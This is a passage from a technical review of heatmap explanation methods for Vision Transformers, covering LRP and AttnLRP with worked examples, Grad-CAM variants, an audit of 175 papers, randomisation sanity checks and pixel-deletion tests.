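Partial LRP stops at the last attention table, and it performs much better than LRP carried down to the pixels. This is consistent with the faults described above, which can distort the result further at each additional layer.

The new method clearly beat rollout on overlap with outlines, and by a smaller margin on the removal tests. Most of its advantage comes from the last block. Using only that block's table, without multiplying across layers, gave a mean IoU of 59.93% and an area of 18.01 with the most relevant pixels removed first, both better than any of the baselines.

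LRP may not be essential either. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), a follow-up by the same researchers, weights attention by its gradient alone. On a plain ViT, omitting LRP is the only difference between the two methods. Achtibat and colleagues report that this simplification made explanations more faithful in layers where one sequence attends to another.

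### A photograph with a cat and a dog

Class-specificity is easiest to check by hand in a network with one attention head. Suppose patch 1 shows a cat and patch 2 a dog, and the CLS token attends to each with a weight of 0.5. Their value vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 4), so the head's output is (2, 2). The classifier applies weights of (2, −1) for "cat" and (−1, 3) for "dog" directly to this output.

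| Quantity | Patch 1 (cat) | Patch 2 (dog) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, either class | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to the "cat" logit | 4 | −2 |
| Map for "cat" by Chefer and colleagues | 4 | 0 |
| Contribution to the "dog" logit | −2 | 6 |
| Map for "dog" by Chefer and colleagues | 0 | 6 |

For "cat", only the first entry of the output contributes positively, so it receives all the relevance, which is 1. That entry came entirely from patch 1, so half of its relevance goes to patch 1's attention weight and half to patch 1's value. The gradient of the "cat" logit with respect to that attention weight is 4 × 2 = 8, and multiplying it by the weight's relevance gives 0.5 × 8 = 4. The same calculation for "dog" selects patch 2.

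Real photographs gave a similar result. Chefer and colleagues drew heatmaps for pictures that contained objects of two classes. Their method and Grad-CAM produced a different map for each class, while the maps from the other methods hardly changed. They judged these examples by eye, but a measurement also supports the result. When they used their method to explain the correct class instead of the predicted one, the area for removing the most relevant pixels first fell from 17.03 to 16.04, an improvement. For LRP down to the pixels, it stayed at about 41.9. The improvement is small partly because the correct and predicted classes are the same whenever the network is right.

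An LRP map can vary with the chosen class in a small example but barely change in a deep network, because conspicuous regions of the image tend to dominate the map whichever class is chosen. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) describes one remedy, contrastive LRP, which compares the signal for the chosen class with the signals for other classes.

Relevance is already close to an activation times its gradient, so multiplying it by a gradient again roughly squares the gradient. Achtibat and colleagues object that the result no longer measures a contribution to the logit. In the example, the "cat" map happens to show patch 1's true contribution of 4, but it omits the dog's −2, so it adds up to 4 when the logit is 2.

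### Rules for softmax and products in AttnLRP

AttnLRP returns to the original aim of dividing up the logit. For a product of two activations, Achtibat and colleagues give each factor half of the relevance, so in 2 × 3 = 6, each number receives 3. They show that this share equals the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint result fairly, if zero stands for an absent factor.

For layer normalisation, they follow *XAI for Transformers* and treat the standard deviation as a constant, so the division passes relevance back unchanged.

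For softmax, they approximate the function by a straight line around its current inputs. If xᵢ is an input, sᵢ the corresponding output and Rᵢ the relevance that arrives at that output, the input receives

xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

The constant term of the straight line absorbs the rest. Achtibat and colleagues consider this correct because softmax gives a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero.

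In the cat and dog example, the contributions to the "cat" logit are 4 and −2. The product rule assigns half of each to the values and half to the attention weights, so relevances of 2 and −1 arrive at the softmax. If both softmax inputs are 1, their relevances are 1 × (2 − 0.5 × 1) = 1.5 and 1 × (−1 − 0.5 × 1) = −1.5. These add up to zero, so half of the logit of 2 has gone into the constant term.

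CP-LRP, the method from *XAI for Transformers*, avoids this loss by treating the attention weights as constants and sending all the relevance to the values. It would assign 4 to the cat patch and −2 to the dog patch, which add up to the logit. But it can't explain why the network attended to those patches, since no relevance reaches the queries and keys.

ViTs needed a further change because their relevance maps are noisy. Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule in most layers that have learned weights. The rule multiplies every positive contribution by 1 + γ before dividing up the relevance. In the first example of this section, the contributions were 6 and −2 and the relevance was 4. With γ = 0.25, the contributions count as 7.5 and −2, and the shares become 5.45 and −1.45. As γ grows, the shares approach 4 and 0.

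The team tested three ViTs on 3,200 ImageNet images by setting pixels to zero, once starting with the least relevant pixels and once with the most relevant. Each order produces a curve of the class's logit. The score is the area between the two curves, and a higher score is better.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP with γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |
| CP-LRP with γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
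| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| CP-LRP with ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Grad-CAM on last-layer attention | 0.27 | 0.19 | 2.21 |
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for image segments, here from 2,000 altered copies of each photograph. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Gradient-weighted rollout is the simplified method from the 2021 follow-up.

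The γ-rule accounts for most of the gain. On ViT-B/16, it raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06, while the new rules for softmax and products added only 0.13. The researchers chose the γ settings with the same kind of removal test, and they warn that other models may need different values. They also tuned several of the rival methods. They recommend leaving out the softmax rule for ordinary ViTs when speed matters, because it improves the result so little. They did not compare their ViT heatmaps with object outlines, as Chefer and colleagues did in their segmentation tests.

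### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) found that part of the relevance reaching a patch token belongs to its position embedding, not its pixels. Earlier methods ignored that part, which broke conservation of relevance. The new method assigns relevance to positions as well.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes LRP easier to apply to new networks. Its method follows the record of elementary operations that software already keeps to compute gradients, so it doesn't need a rule for each type of layer.

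*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends LRP to Transformers such as Swin, which merge tokens between stages. It has one rule for each of four types of operation: weighted sums, products of activations, normalisation, and steps that only rearrange numbers. Merging four neighbouring tokens, for instance, is a rearrangement followed by a weighted sum.

Their experiments show that a faulty explanation can easily look like a good one. They applied AttnLRP to five such networks without adding rules for the merging steps, then divided the total relevance at the pixels by the logit. Perfect conservation would give 1, but the result was 3.08 for Swin-B and zero for the other four. The brightest point still lay on the object in 80% to 98% of the images, because even a map whose values sum to zero has a brightest point. With HiLRP, the brightest point lay on the object in 96% to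 98% of images.

HiLRP's totals ranged from 0.13 to 0.77, so its heatmaps don't fully account for the logit either. Nishankar and colleagues proved that most steps conserve relevance between tokens, but the γ-rule causes losses where the network turns pixels into tokens. In their measurements, treating attention weights as constants preserved 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's softmax rule. HiLRP therefore uses constant weights, although this makes localisation somewhat worse. On an ordinary ViT-B, its heatmap's brightest point was on the object in 70% of images, compared with 78% for AttnLRP.

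One check that doesn't depend on object labels compared heatmaps with estimated Shapley values for image segments. On EfficientViT-B2, a Transformer without softmax attention, the rank correlation was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On Swin-T, the two were almost equal, at 0.53 and 0.52. The test used only 50 images, so small differences between methods mean little.

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) introduces GradSkip, which refines two simplifications in the method of Chefer and colleagues. That method averages all the heads equally and gives the residual connection a fixed weight. GradSkip gives more weight to heads that have large gradients and concentrate their attention on few patches. It also recalculates the residual connection's share of the relevance in every layer, by multiplying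 activations by their gradients and adding up the absolute values. If the sum is 30 for a block's output and 10 for the input that bypasses it, 75% of the relevance goes through the attention step and 25% along the residual connection.

On ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with labelled regions, GradSkip's mean IoU was 53.94% higher than that of the next best method. On ImageNet and BloodMNIST, a set of blood cell images, Buratti and colleagues report the best faithfulness results so far, using less than a fourteenth of the computation of the strongest existing methods. However, GradSkip works with absolute values, so it would count contributions of 4 and −2 as 4 and 2 and can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

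LRP is also used to compare networks with people. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared a ViT's LRP maps with eye-tracking data for bird photographs, chest X-rays and faces. A close match would make the maps more plausible, but it would not show that they describe the network correctly.

### Choices and missing evidence

Many ways of dividing up the logit satisfy conservation. Shares of 6 and −2, 5.45 and −1.45, or 4 and 0 all add up to 4, and γ determines which of them a viewer sees. Nishankar and colleagues concede that the theory doesn't determine γ, although localisation depended on it in every network they tested. On EfficientViT-B2, even the total relevance changed with γ. Anyone who publishes an LRP heatmap should therefore report the rules and settings, and could draw the map for a second value of γ to see which regions stay bright.

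Methods also differ in how they treat negative evidence. Chefer and colleagues' method hides it, as Grad-CAM's ReLU does. AttnLRP and CP-LRP can give it a negative value, so they are better for finding out why a score was low, as long as the colour scale shows negative values.

### When a token no longer stands for its patch

Chefer and colleagues point out that each attention layer mixes more context into every token, so a token in a late layer may no longer describe its own patch. Suppose patch 1 shows sky, and an early layer adds information about a dog's ear from patch 2 to patch 1's token. If that information later reaches the CLS token through patch 1's token, a map of the last layer highlights the sky.

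Multiplying the tables of all the layers passes some of the weight on to patch 2, but the correction is imprecise. A token in ViT-B/16 has 768 entries, some of which might describe the sky and others the ear. The product has only one number for each pair of tokens, so it doesn't show which entries the CLS token used. If patch 1's token drew equally on both patches, they get equal shares of its weight, even if the CLS token used only the entries describing the ear.

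LRP down to the pixels follows each entry separately, so it could assign all the relevance for the ear to patch 2 if its rules are accurate in every layer in between. This is the main argument for AttnLRP and its successors over methods that only combine attention tables.

The problem matters more in some networks than in others. In tests by Chefer and colleagues, a map from the last block alone had a mean IoU of 59.93% with object outlines, compared with 39.06% for a map from the second block. The last block's map would probably not have matched the outlines so well if its tokens had lost their connection to their own patches. But this result is for one ViT, and Ghiasi and colleagues found that in a similar model, almost any single patch token from the last layer could identify the whole image. Eshghi and colleagues list aligning tokens with pixels as an unsolved difficulty of token-based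 heatmaps.

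## Grad-CAM applied to Vision Transformers

Relevance propagation needs a suitable rule for every operation in a Transformer. Many researchers apply Grad-CAM to ViTs instead, because existing software can produce a heatmap from one backward pass. In a CNN, Grad-CAM weights and adds up the feature maps that a convolutional layer outputs. A ViT contains several sets of numbers that could take the place of these feature maps, and they give different heatmaps. "Grad-CAM on a ViT" can therefore refer to any of several calculations, which Wall and colleagues have catalogued.

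### Numbers that can replace the feature maps

Each ViT block normalises its tokens twice, once before attention and once before the feed-forward network. Let X be the tokens entering the block, and R the tokens after the first residual connection, which adds the attention output to X. Wall and colleagues list six candidates.

| Label | What it contains | Formula | Size in ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
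| F₁ | Tokens after the first normalisation | LN₁(X) | 197 × 768 |
| F₂ | Attention weights of one head | softmax(QKᵀ / √64) | 197 × 197 |
| F₃ | Output of one head | F₂V | 197 × 64 |
| F₄ | Tokens after the second normalisation | LN₂(R) | 197 × 768 |
| F₅ | Output of the feed-forward network | MLP(F₄) | 197 × 768 |
| F₆ | Output of the whole block | R + F₅ | 197 × 768 |

Here LN is layer normalisation, MLP is the feed-forward network, and Q, K and V hold the head's queries, keys and values.

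With F₁, F₄, F₅ or F₆, each of a token's 768 entries is treated as a channel, and the values of that entry across the 196 patches form a feature map. The resulting heatmap shows which patches contain features that support the class. With F₂, each of the block's 12 heads is a channel, and the CLS token's row of attention weights in that head is the feature map. This heatmap shows which of the CLS token's attention weights on patches support the class.

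The choice of block also matters because F₁ describes each patch separately only in the first block, before attention has mixed the tokens.

### Patch gradients or the CLS gradient

The most direct translation of Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit y over the patch tokens:

αₖ = (1/196) Σᵢ ∂y/∂F(i,k)

where i runs over the patches and k is the channel. Another option is to use only the gradient at the CLS token:

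αₖ = ∂y/∂F(CLS,k)

Either way, the value for patch i is

L(i) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ F(i,k))

The CLS version takes each channel's weight from the CLS token and applies it to the patch tokens, which makes sense only if the channel has the same meaning in both.

Grad-CAM averages gradients over patches, which can cause the same error as in CNNs that weight positions differently. Suppose the last block has one head and one channel, two patches both have the value 2, and the CLS token attends to them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the head passes the values on unchanged and its output is the logit, the logit is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2. With the attention weights treated as fixed, the gradients are 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both patches a value of 1, although they contributed 1.8 and 0.2. Averaging removes the difference in attention between the patches, which HiResCAM would keep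 by multiplying each value by its own gradient.

### Why maps from the last layer can be blank

In a ViT that classifies from the CLS token, no information moves between tokens after the last attention step, because the feed-forward network and the normalisation process each token separately. Changing a patch token at that point cannot change the logit, so the logit's gradient with respect to that token is zero. The gradient averaged over patches is therefore zero for every channel, which makes the whole heatmap zero.

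This affects F₃, F₄, F₅ and F₆ in the last block. F₁ is unaffected because it comes before the attention step, so it can still influence the CLS token. F₂ is unaffected if the software uses the CLS token's row. In Wall and colleagues' ViT-B/16 examples, patch-averaged maps from the final layer were nearly blank, while maps from intermediate layers often looked more plausible.

Using the CLS gradient avoids a blank map, but the heatmap then shows roughly the score the classifier would give each patch token, even though the classifier never receives those tokens. This happens because the gradient at the last block's output is the classifier's weights for the class, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. Cheng and colleagues (2025), who developed the GradToken method for Transformers, point out that training gives the other tokens in the last layer no direct objective. Those tokens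 may still contain enough information to identify the class, as Ghiasi and colleagues found, but that information has spread across the image.

*Token-CAM* is a recent method that applies classifier weights to patch tokens directly. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) defines it for CLIP models as

M(u,v) = φ(w · F(u,v))

where F(u,v) is the token at row u and column v after the last normalisation, w contains the class's weights and φ is the post-processing. The definition specifies the tokens, the grid and the source of the weights, so others can repeat the calculation. But if the classifier reads only the CLS token, the cells are still hypothetical scores and do not add up to the logit.

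### Combining heads and rebuilding the grid

Maps based on F₂ or F₃ also have to combine the heads, either by summing them before the ReLU or by applying the ReLU to each head and then summing. If a patch has a value of 3 in one head and −2 in another, summing first gives 1. Applying the ReLU first gives 3, because the head that counts against the class can no longer offset the one that supports it.

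Papers use the name Grad-CAM both for the usual formula, which multiplies attention weights by their average gradient, and for a variant that multiplies each weight by its own gradient. Suppose one head gives two patches weights of 0.6 and 0.4, with gradients of 4 and −2. The average gradient is 1, so the usual formula gives (0.6, 0.4). The variant gives (2.4, 0) after negative values are set to zero.

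Finally, the software removes the CLS token and any other token without a position in the image, such as a register. It puts the 196 patch values back in their 14 by 14 grid, then enlarges the grid and rescales its values as for a CNN.

### The same software can give different maps

The pytorch-grad-cam library makes many of these choices for its users, but naming the library does not fully identify the heatmap. Its *Introduction* suggests F₁ of the last block for ViTs, while its tutorial *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* uses the output of the second-to-last block.

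These two choices differ by only one normalisation, because each block's output is the next block's input. The difference can still matter in models with outlier tokens, whose large norms can dominate a map made from the unnormalised output. Normalisation brings their values closer in size to those of other tokens.

The library also averages the maps if a user selects several layers. One optional setting combines results for flipped and brightened copies of the image, and another keeps only the main pattern in the weighted activations. According to the documentation, combining results from the altered copies centres the map better around objects. This makes the map more plausible but not necessarily more faithful to the model, so a paper should report these settings.

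### Why Swin suits the method better

Swin averages its final 7 by 7 grid of tokens and applies a linear classifier, as ResNet-50 does with its last grid. Grad-CAM on that grid therefore gives the same heatmap as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the ReLU.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) applies CAM in the same way to any ViT that averages its patch tokens and demonstrates this on a pretrained Swin.

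The equality holds only for the tokens that enter the average. The library's tutorial uses Swin's final normalisation, where the equality holds. The *Introduction* suggests the first normalisation inside the last block, but an attention step and a feed-forward network follow that layer, so the equality fails there.

Even an exact map of token contributions may not show precisely where the evidence is in the image. In Swin's last stage, one attention window of 7 by 7 tokens covers the whole grid, so any token can include information from any other. Each grid cell also covers 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 16 by 16 in ViT-B/16.

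A final grid alone doesn't make Grad-CAM reliable, either. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks. Two versions of EfficientViT also ended in a 7 by 7 grid, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the box around the object in only 70% of images for one and 55% for the other, compared with about 60% for a random point. The features in EfficientViT's last grid varied much less between positions than Swin's, which the researchers think contributed to the failure.

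### An audit of 175 papers

To see how researchers handle these choices, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar on April 17, 2026 for papers from 2021 onwards that mentioned both Grad-CAM and Vision Transformers. They kept the roughly 550 papers available from the Computer Vision Foundation's open-access collection, the NeurIPS conference proceedings or the journal *IEEE Access*. They read these by hand, found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a ViT or similar model, and recorded which earlier work each of these cited for the method.

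| Basis given for using Grad-CAM on a ViT | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited only methods designed for CNNs | 101 | 58% |
| Justified the adaptation or explicitly relied on work that described one | 26 | 15% |
| Cited such work without saying that they used its method | 18 | 10% |
| Cited only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 | 10% |
| Cited nothing for the method | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 each described a distinct adaptation, and the other 13 used one of these. Six of the adaptations used token features and seven used attention weights, so there was no agreement even on the kind of number to visualize.

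Some descriptions of how Grad-CAM was applied to Vision Transformers remained incomplete. In a paper on classifying lung nodules, each token gets one weight, the average of the gradients over its entries, whereas ordinary Grad-CAM computes one weight per channel. The formula, as Wall and colleagues reproduce it, then adds up the weighted tokens, which would leave one number per channel and no positions to draw in a heatmap. The published heatmap presumably came from a different calculation, but a reader can't tell which one.

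Wall and colleagues estimate that a single ViT-B/16 can produce well over 100 plausible maps for one image and class. Twelve blocks, six sets of numbers and two ways of choosing the gradients give 144 combinations, a few of them blank. Raw attention adds 12 more. For a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, while others highlighted its surroundings or looked almost inverted. If researchers try several maps and publish the one that looks best, the heatmap partly reflects their expectations. The audit doesn't show how often this happens.

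The audit's percentages describe only the selected sources. The sample excludes medical journals and many specialist venues, and the figures for 2026 cover only part of the year. Wall and colleagues also had to interpret vague descriptions, and some authors may have documented the details in their code. The audit defined ViTs broadly, including Swin and hybrids with convolutional layers, for which citing the original method is more defensible. But only 10 of the 175 papers used hybrids, and the coding table lists only a few Swin models.

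The audit measured how well papers describe their method, not whether the heatmaps are faithful. Poor reporting matters most when a heatmap does more than illustrate a result. Grad-CAM served only as a visualization in 135 papers, but 17 used it for quantitative analysis and 23 made it part of a larger system, for example to outline objects. In those larger systems, an unreported choice can change the system's output as well as the heatmap.

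### Extra choices when the model also reads text

Of the 175 papers, 54 applied Grad-CAM to a vision-language model, which processes images together with text. Some of these models connect the two through cross-attention, in which the queries come from text tokens and the keys and values come from image tokens. Each head's attention weights form a table with one row per text token and one column per image token.

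The row for a word can serve as a feature map. For word j, image patch i and head h, Wall and colleagues give this version:

αₕⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₕ(j,i)

Lⱼ(i) = ReLU(Σₕ αₕⱼ Aₕ(j,i))

Here A contains the attention weights and N is the number of image patches. The score y might measure how well the image matches the text, or how strongly the model favours an answer to a question. Later outputs of the cross-attention block have one entry per text token instead of one per patch, so they can't form an image.

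BLIP is a vision-language model that can judge whether a caption matches a photograph. Wall and colleagues gave it the caption "A dog on a white bed" and used the logit for a match to compute a separate map for each text token in every cross-attention layer. The highlighted regions changed with the word and the layer. Maps from intermediate layers were more concentrated, while those from later layers became diffuse or disappeared for ordinary words.

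The gradients for individual words disappear for much the same reason as a ViT's last-layer maps. If the model computes the matching score from the text's CLS token, the other text tokens stop affecting the score near the end of the network. One remedy is to take the head weights from the CLS token's gradients and apply them to the chosen word's attention map. The heatmap still depends on the word, but the weights no longer measure that word's effect on the score.

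ALBEF, a 2021 vision-language model whose developers included Selvaraju, is the most common source for such maps. Eight papers in the audit explicitly adopted its approach, which has two versions. The first uses the similarity between image and text as its score and takes the CLS token's attention in the last layer of the image encoder, averaged over heads. The second uses the matching score and the cross-attention in the third layer of the part that combines image and text, averaged over heads and words. The developers reported that the second version linked words to image regions more precisely. Citing ALBEF alone therefore does not specify which score or which part of the model produced the map.

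Averaging over words gives "a" and "on" as much influence as "dog". A map for the whole caption may highlight both the dog and the bed, so it can't show that the model connected the word "dog" with the right animal. For CLIP, which compares images and text without cross-attention, Eshghi and colleagues note that the explanation depends on how the user words the text. If the score passes through a softmax, the explanation also depends on the alternative texts supplied.

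The sign of the score can also matter. One segmentation method in the audit multiplies attention weights by the positive gradients of a matching loss, which training minimizes. Raising a weight with a positive gradient increases the loss and makes the match worse. As written, the formula would keep the wrong weights, so the code may reverse the sign somewhere, and a reader would need to know that to reproduce the map.

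### Whether to keep using Grad-CAM on ViTs

Wall and colleagues think a Grad-CAM heatmap for a ViT can be useful if researchers state exactly how they made it and claim only what that calculation can support. They don't recommend one correct version of the method. Nishankar and colleagues go further and call Grad-CAM a strong, computationally light default for finding objects with ViTs, except in networks with linear attention such as EfficientViT. Grad-CAM also works on many designs for which AttnLRP's published software has no suitable rules, although HiLRP now covers some of them.

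Others argue for methods designed for Transformers. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* criticizes Grad-CAM for using gradients only from the deepest layers and producing a coarse map. Cheng and colleagues show examples where Grad-CAM misses the target object. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) propose LeGrad, which treats the gradient with respect to the attention weights as the explanation and combines it across all layers. This avoids the need to choose a single layer.

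Grad-CAM scored poorly in the comparisons by Chefer and colleagues and by Achtibat and colleagues, but both used versions based on last-layer attention, which Chefer and colleagues described as "the best way we found to apply GradCAM". The results are evidence against that adaptation, but they are less conclusive about Grad-CAM in general because neither comparison tested maps made from F₁.

Nishankar and colleagues used F₁ from the last block of a ViT-B/16. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the object's box in 93% of images, compared with 83% for AttnLRP and 64% for attention rollout. This is an easy test, since a random point would fall inside the box about 60% of the time, and the test measures localisation rather than faithfulness. Only 56% of the total brightness of Grad-CAM's maps lay within the object's exact outline.

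For Swin and other networks that average their final tokens, Grad-CAM at the final layer has a clear meaning, and there is little reason to avoid it. For a ViT that classifies from the CLS token, an F₁ map is a reasonable quick check of where class-related features are. Explaining how those features contributed to the prediction requires a method that accounts for attention, such as relevance propagation.

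### What a paper needs to report

Wall and colleagues say that citing the original Grad-CAM paper or a software library is not enough. Authors can save space by citing a work that fully defines the version they used, as long as they state any changes. The following list is based on these recommendations and the software differences described above.

1. The exact model, the block and the set of numbers used as feature maps, such as F₁ or F₆.
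2. The score that the gradients explain, including the class and whether it is a logit or a probability. For a vision-language model, this includes the full text and any alternatives.
3. The tokens whose gradients determine the weights, and whether the method averages these gradients or multiplies them entry by entry.
4. The way the method combines heads, layers and words, and whether this happens before or after the ReLU.
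5. The tokens removed before rebuilding the grid, the size of the grid, and the enlargement and rescaling.
6. The software version and any smoothing.

For a ViT-B/16, most of this fits into two sentences: "We used the tokens after the first normalisation in block 12 and averaged the gradients of the predicted class's logit over the 196 patch tokens. We removed the CLS token, summed the weighted channels, applied a ReLU, arranged the result in a 14 by 14 grid, enlarged it with bilinear interpolation and rescaled each map from 0 to 1."

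It also helps to publish the code, because such a description can miss differences between implementations. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much Grad-CAM maps for a ViT-B/16 changed after small changes to the image, and got an average of 1.94 with pytorch-grad-cam and 0.27 with their own short implementation. They tested their own implementation on fewer images, but attribute the gap to the software and the choice of layer. However, they describe both versions as using the first normalisation of the last block.

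## Testing whether a heatmap matches the model's computation

Researchers need to test whether a heatmap matches what the network computed, because knowing exactly how the heatmap was made isn't enough to tell. They can change the network and see whether the heatmap changes, or change the image and see whether the network's score changes. They can also build a case in which they already know which parts of the image matter. Each kind of test rests on an assumption that critics have challenged, and different tests sometimes give conflicting results for the same heatmap method.

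### Scrambling the weights or the labels

A heatmap that looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything can't explain what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

In the first test, the researchers replaced the final layer's weights with random numbers and drew the heatmap again. They then randomised the layer before it as well, and continued towards the input until no learned weights remained. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

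In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. It could only do this by memorising the images, and on new images it did no better than guessing. If its heatmaps still resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmap method is insensitive to the relationship between images and labels.

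Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs, and on smaller networks with handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). They concluded that plain pixel gradients and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail. The guided maps hardly changed no matter how many layers the team scrambled. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

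Whether Grad-CAM passes the test, as it did here, depends partly on the measure used to compare heatmaps. One measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness and pattern in small areas. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals during the scrambling as the guided maps did. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth enlargements of a coarse grid, so two of them can share much local structure even when their peaks are in different places.

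For some methods, the result depends on whether the heatmap shows negative values. One method multiplies each pixel by its gradient. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 5 and 4, where 0 is black background, and the gradients are 2, −1, 3 and −2. The products are 0, 0, 15 and −8. If scrambling changes the gradients to 1, 3, −2 and 4, the products become 0, 0, −10 and 16. The signs have flipped, but a heatmap of absolute values still shows two bright pixels on a dark background. Adebayo and colleagues also saw this with integrated gradients. The rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers, yet a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the heatmap.

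### Replies to the randomisation tests

The weight test assumes that the correct heatmaps for a trained and an untrained network differ. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this is often false. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map could highlight the digit for both networks. Similar maps would then not show whether the method works.

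They designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ:

- **Half digits:** The network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- **Digits with shapes:** Some images contained a rectangle or a circle beside the digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape.
- **Pairs of photographs:** Each image joined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the one from the first group of classes, here the espresso, determined the label.

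On these tasks, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks. In the examples with shapes and pairs, both methods highlighted the object that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. They did not test Grad-CAM.

Their evidence consists of example images rather than measurements over a whole dataset. The network for pairs of photographs was also right only about 77% of the time, so it may sometimes have relied on the wrong half. Nie and colleagues objected that they found nearly the same guided map whichever class's logit they started from. The results don't answer this objection, because a method can respond to what a network has learned and still fail to distinguish between classes.

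Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out a different problem, which is that the test rewards noise. Apart from a factor for average brightness, SSIM for a small area is

(2 · cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where A and B are the two heatmaps, cov is their covariance, var is the variance of each and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the result is about 0.8. If the "heatmaps" are fresh random numbers each time, the covariance is about zero and so is the result. Random numbers therefore get an almost perfect score in this test, although they explain nothing. Plain gradients are noisy, which helps them too.

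Binder and colleagues also argue that scrambling the top layers should leave a good heatmap partly unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, whether that layer's weights are learned or random. A faithful map must leave the lake dark in both cases. The team drew LRP maps for VGG-16 before and after scrambling everything above layer 12. Both sets of maps marked facial features and the outline of a fish as relevant, but not grass or the lake. In a ResNet-34, the logits stayed correlated with their original values after the team scrambled a layer, because the residual connections carried information past it.

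When Binder and colleagues instead replaced parts of the image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than plain gradients, so the two kinds of test rank the same methods in opposite orders.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two repairs. One reduces the influence of noise by sampling. The other scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes, instead of comparing two maps with a measure like SSIM. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents the same two repairs.

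A method can also pass the sanity checks because of a simple filter. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) computes a map for every class and compares them at each pixel. If a pixel contributes 3 to the chosen class but 5 to another, the filter sets it to zero in the chosen class's map. In a network with random weights and 1,000 classes, every class is equally likely to have the largest contribution at a pixel, so about 99.9% of the pixels become zero and the map is almost blank. In a trained network, the predicted class has a much larger logit, and its map keeps more pixels. With this filter, both LRP and the product of pixel and gradient passed. The filter removes evidence that other classes share, which can be useful, but it doesn't make the remaining values more accurate.

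*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) also applied the tests to three networks that find and classify objects, and found that the outcome depended more on the network than on the method. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and gives the plain gradient. With Faster R-CNN, scrambling produced a checkerboard pattern that kept the SSIM high even when the pattern shifted. The weight test used only 15 images.

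Passing a randomisation test is at most a necessary condition for faithfulness. A program that turned the network's weights into an arbitrary pattern would pass. Adebayo and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM passed, yet it gives the same heatmap for three two-cell models that use their cells differently. Failing is a serious warning only if the correct heatmaps differ, as they do in the tasks Yona and Greenfeld designed.

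### Removing and restoring pixels

Deletion and insertion tests, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularised in 2018, change the image but not the network. The premise is that removing the pixels the network relied on should lower its score quickly.

A deletion test removes pixels in the order of the heatmap, brightest first, and runs the image through the network after each step. Suppose the class's probability is 0.9 for the whole image, 0.2 with half the pixels removed and 0.1 with all of them removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve. Joining the points with straight lines gives

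0.5 × (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.275 + 0.075 = 0.35

For a second heatmap of the same image, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. The area is then 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. The first heatmap counts as more faithful because it ranked the important pixels higher. Real tests use more steps.

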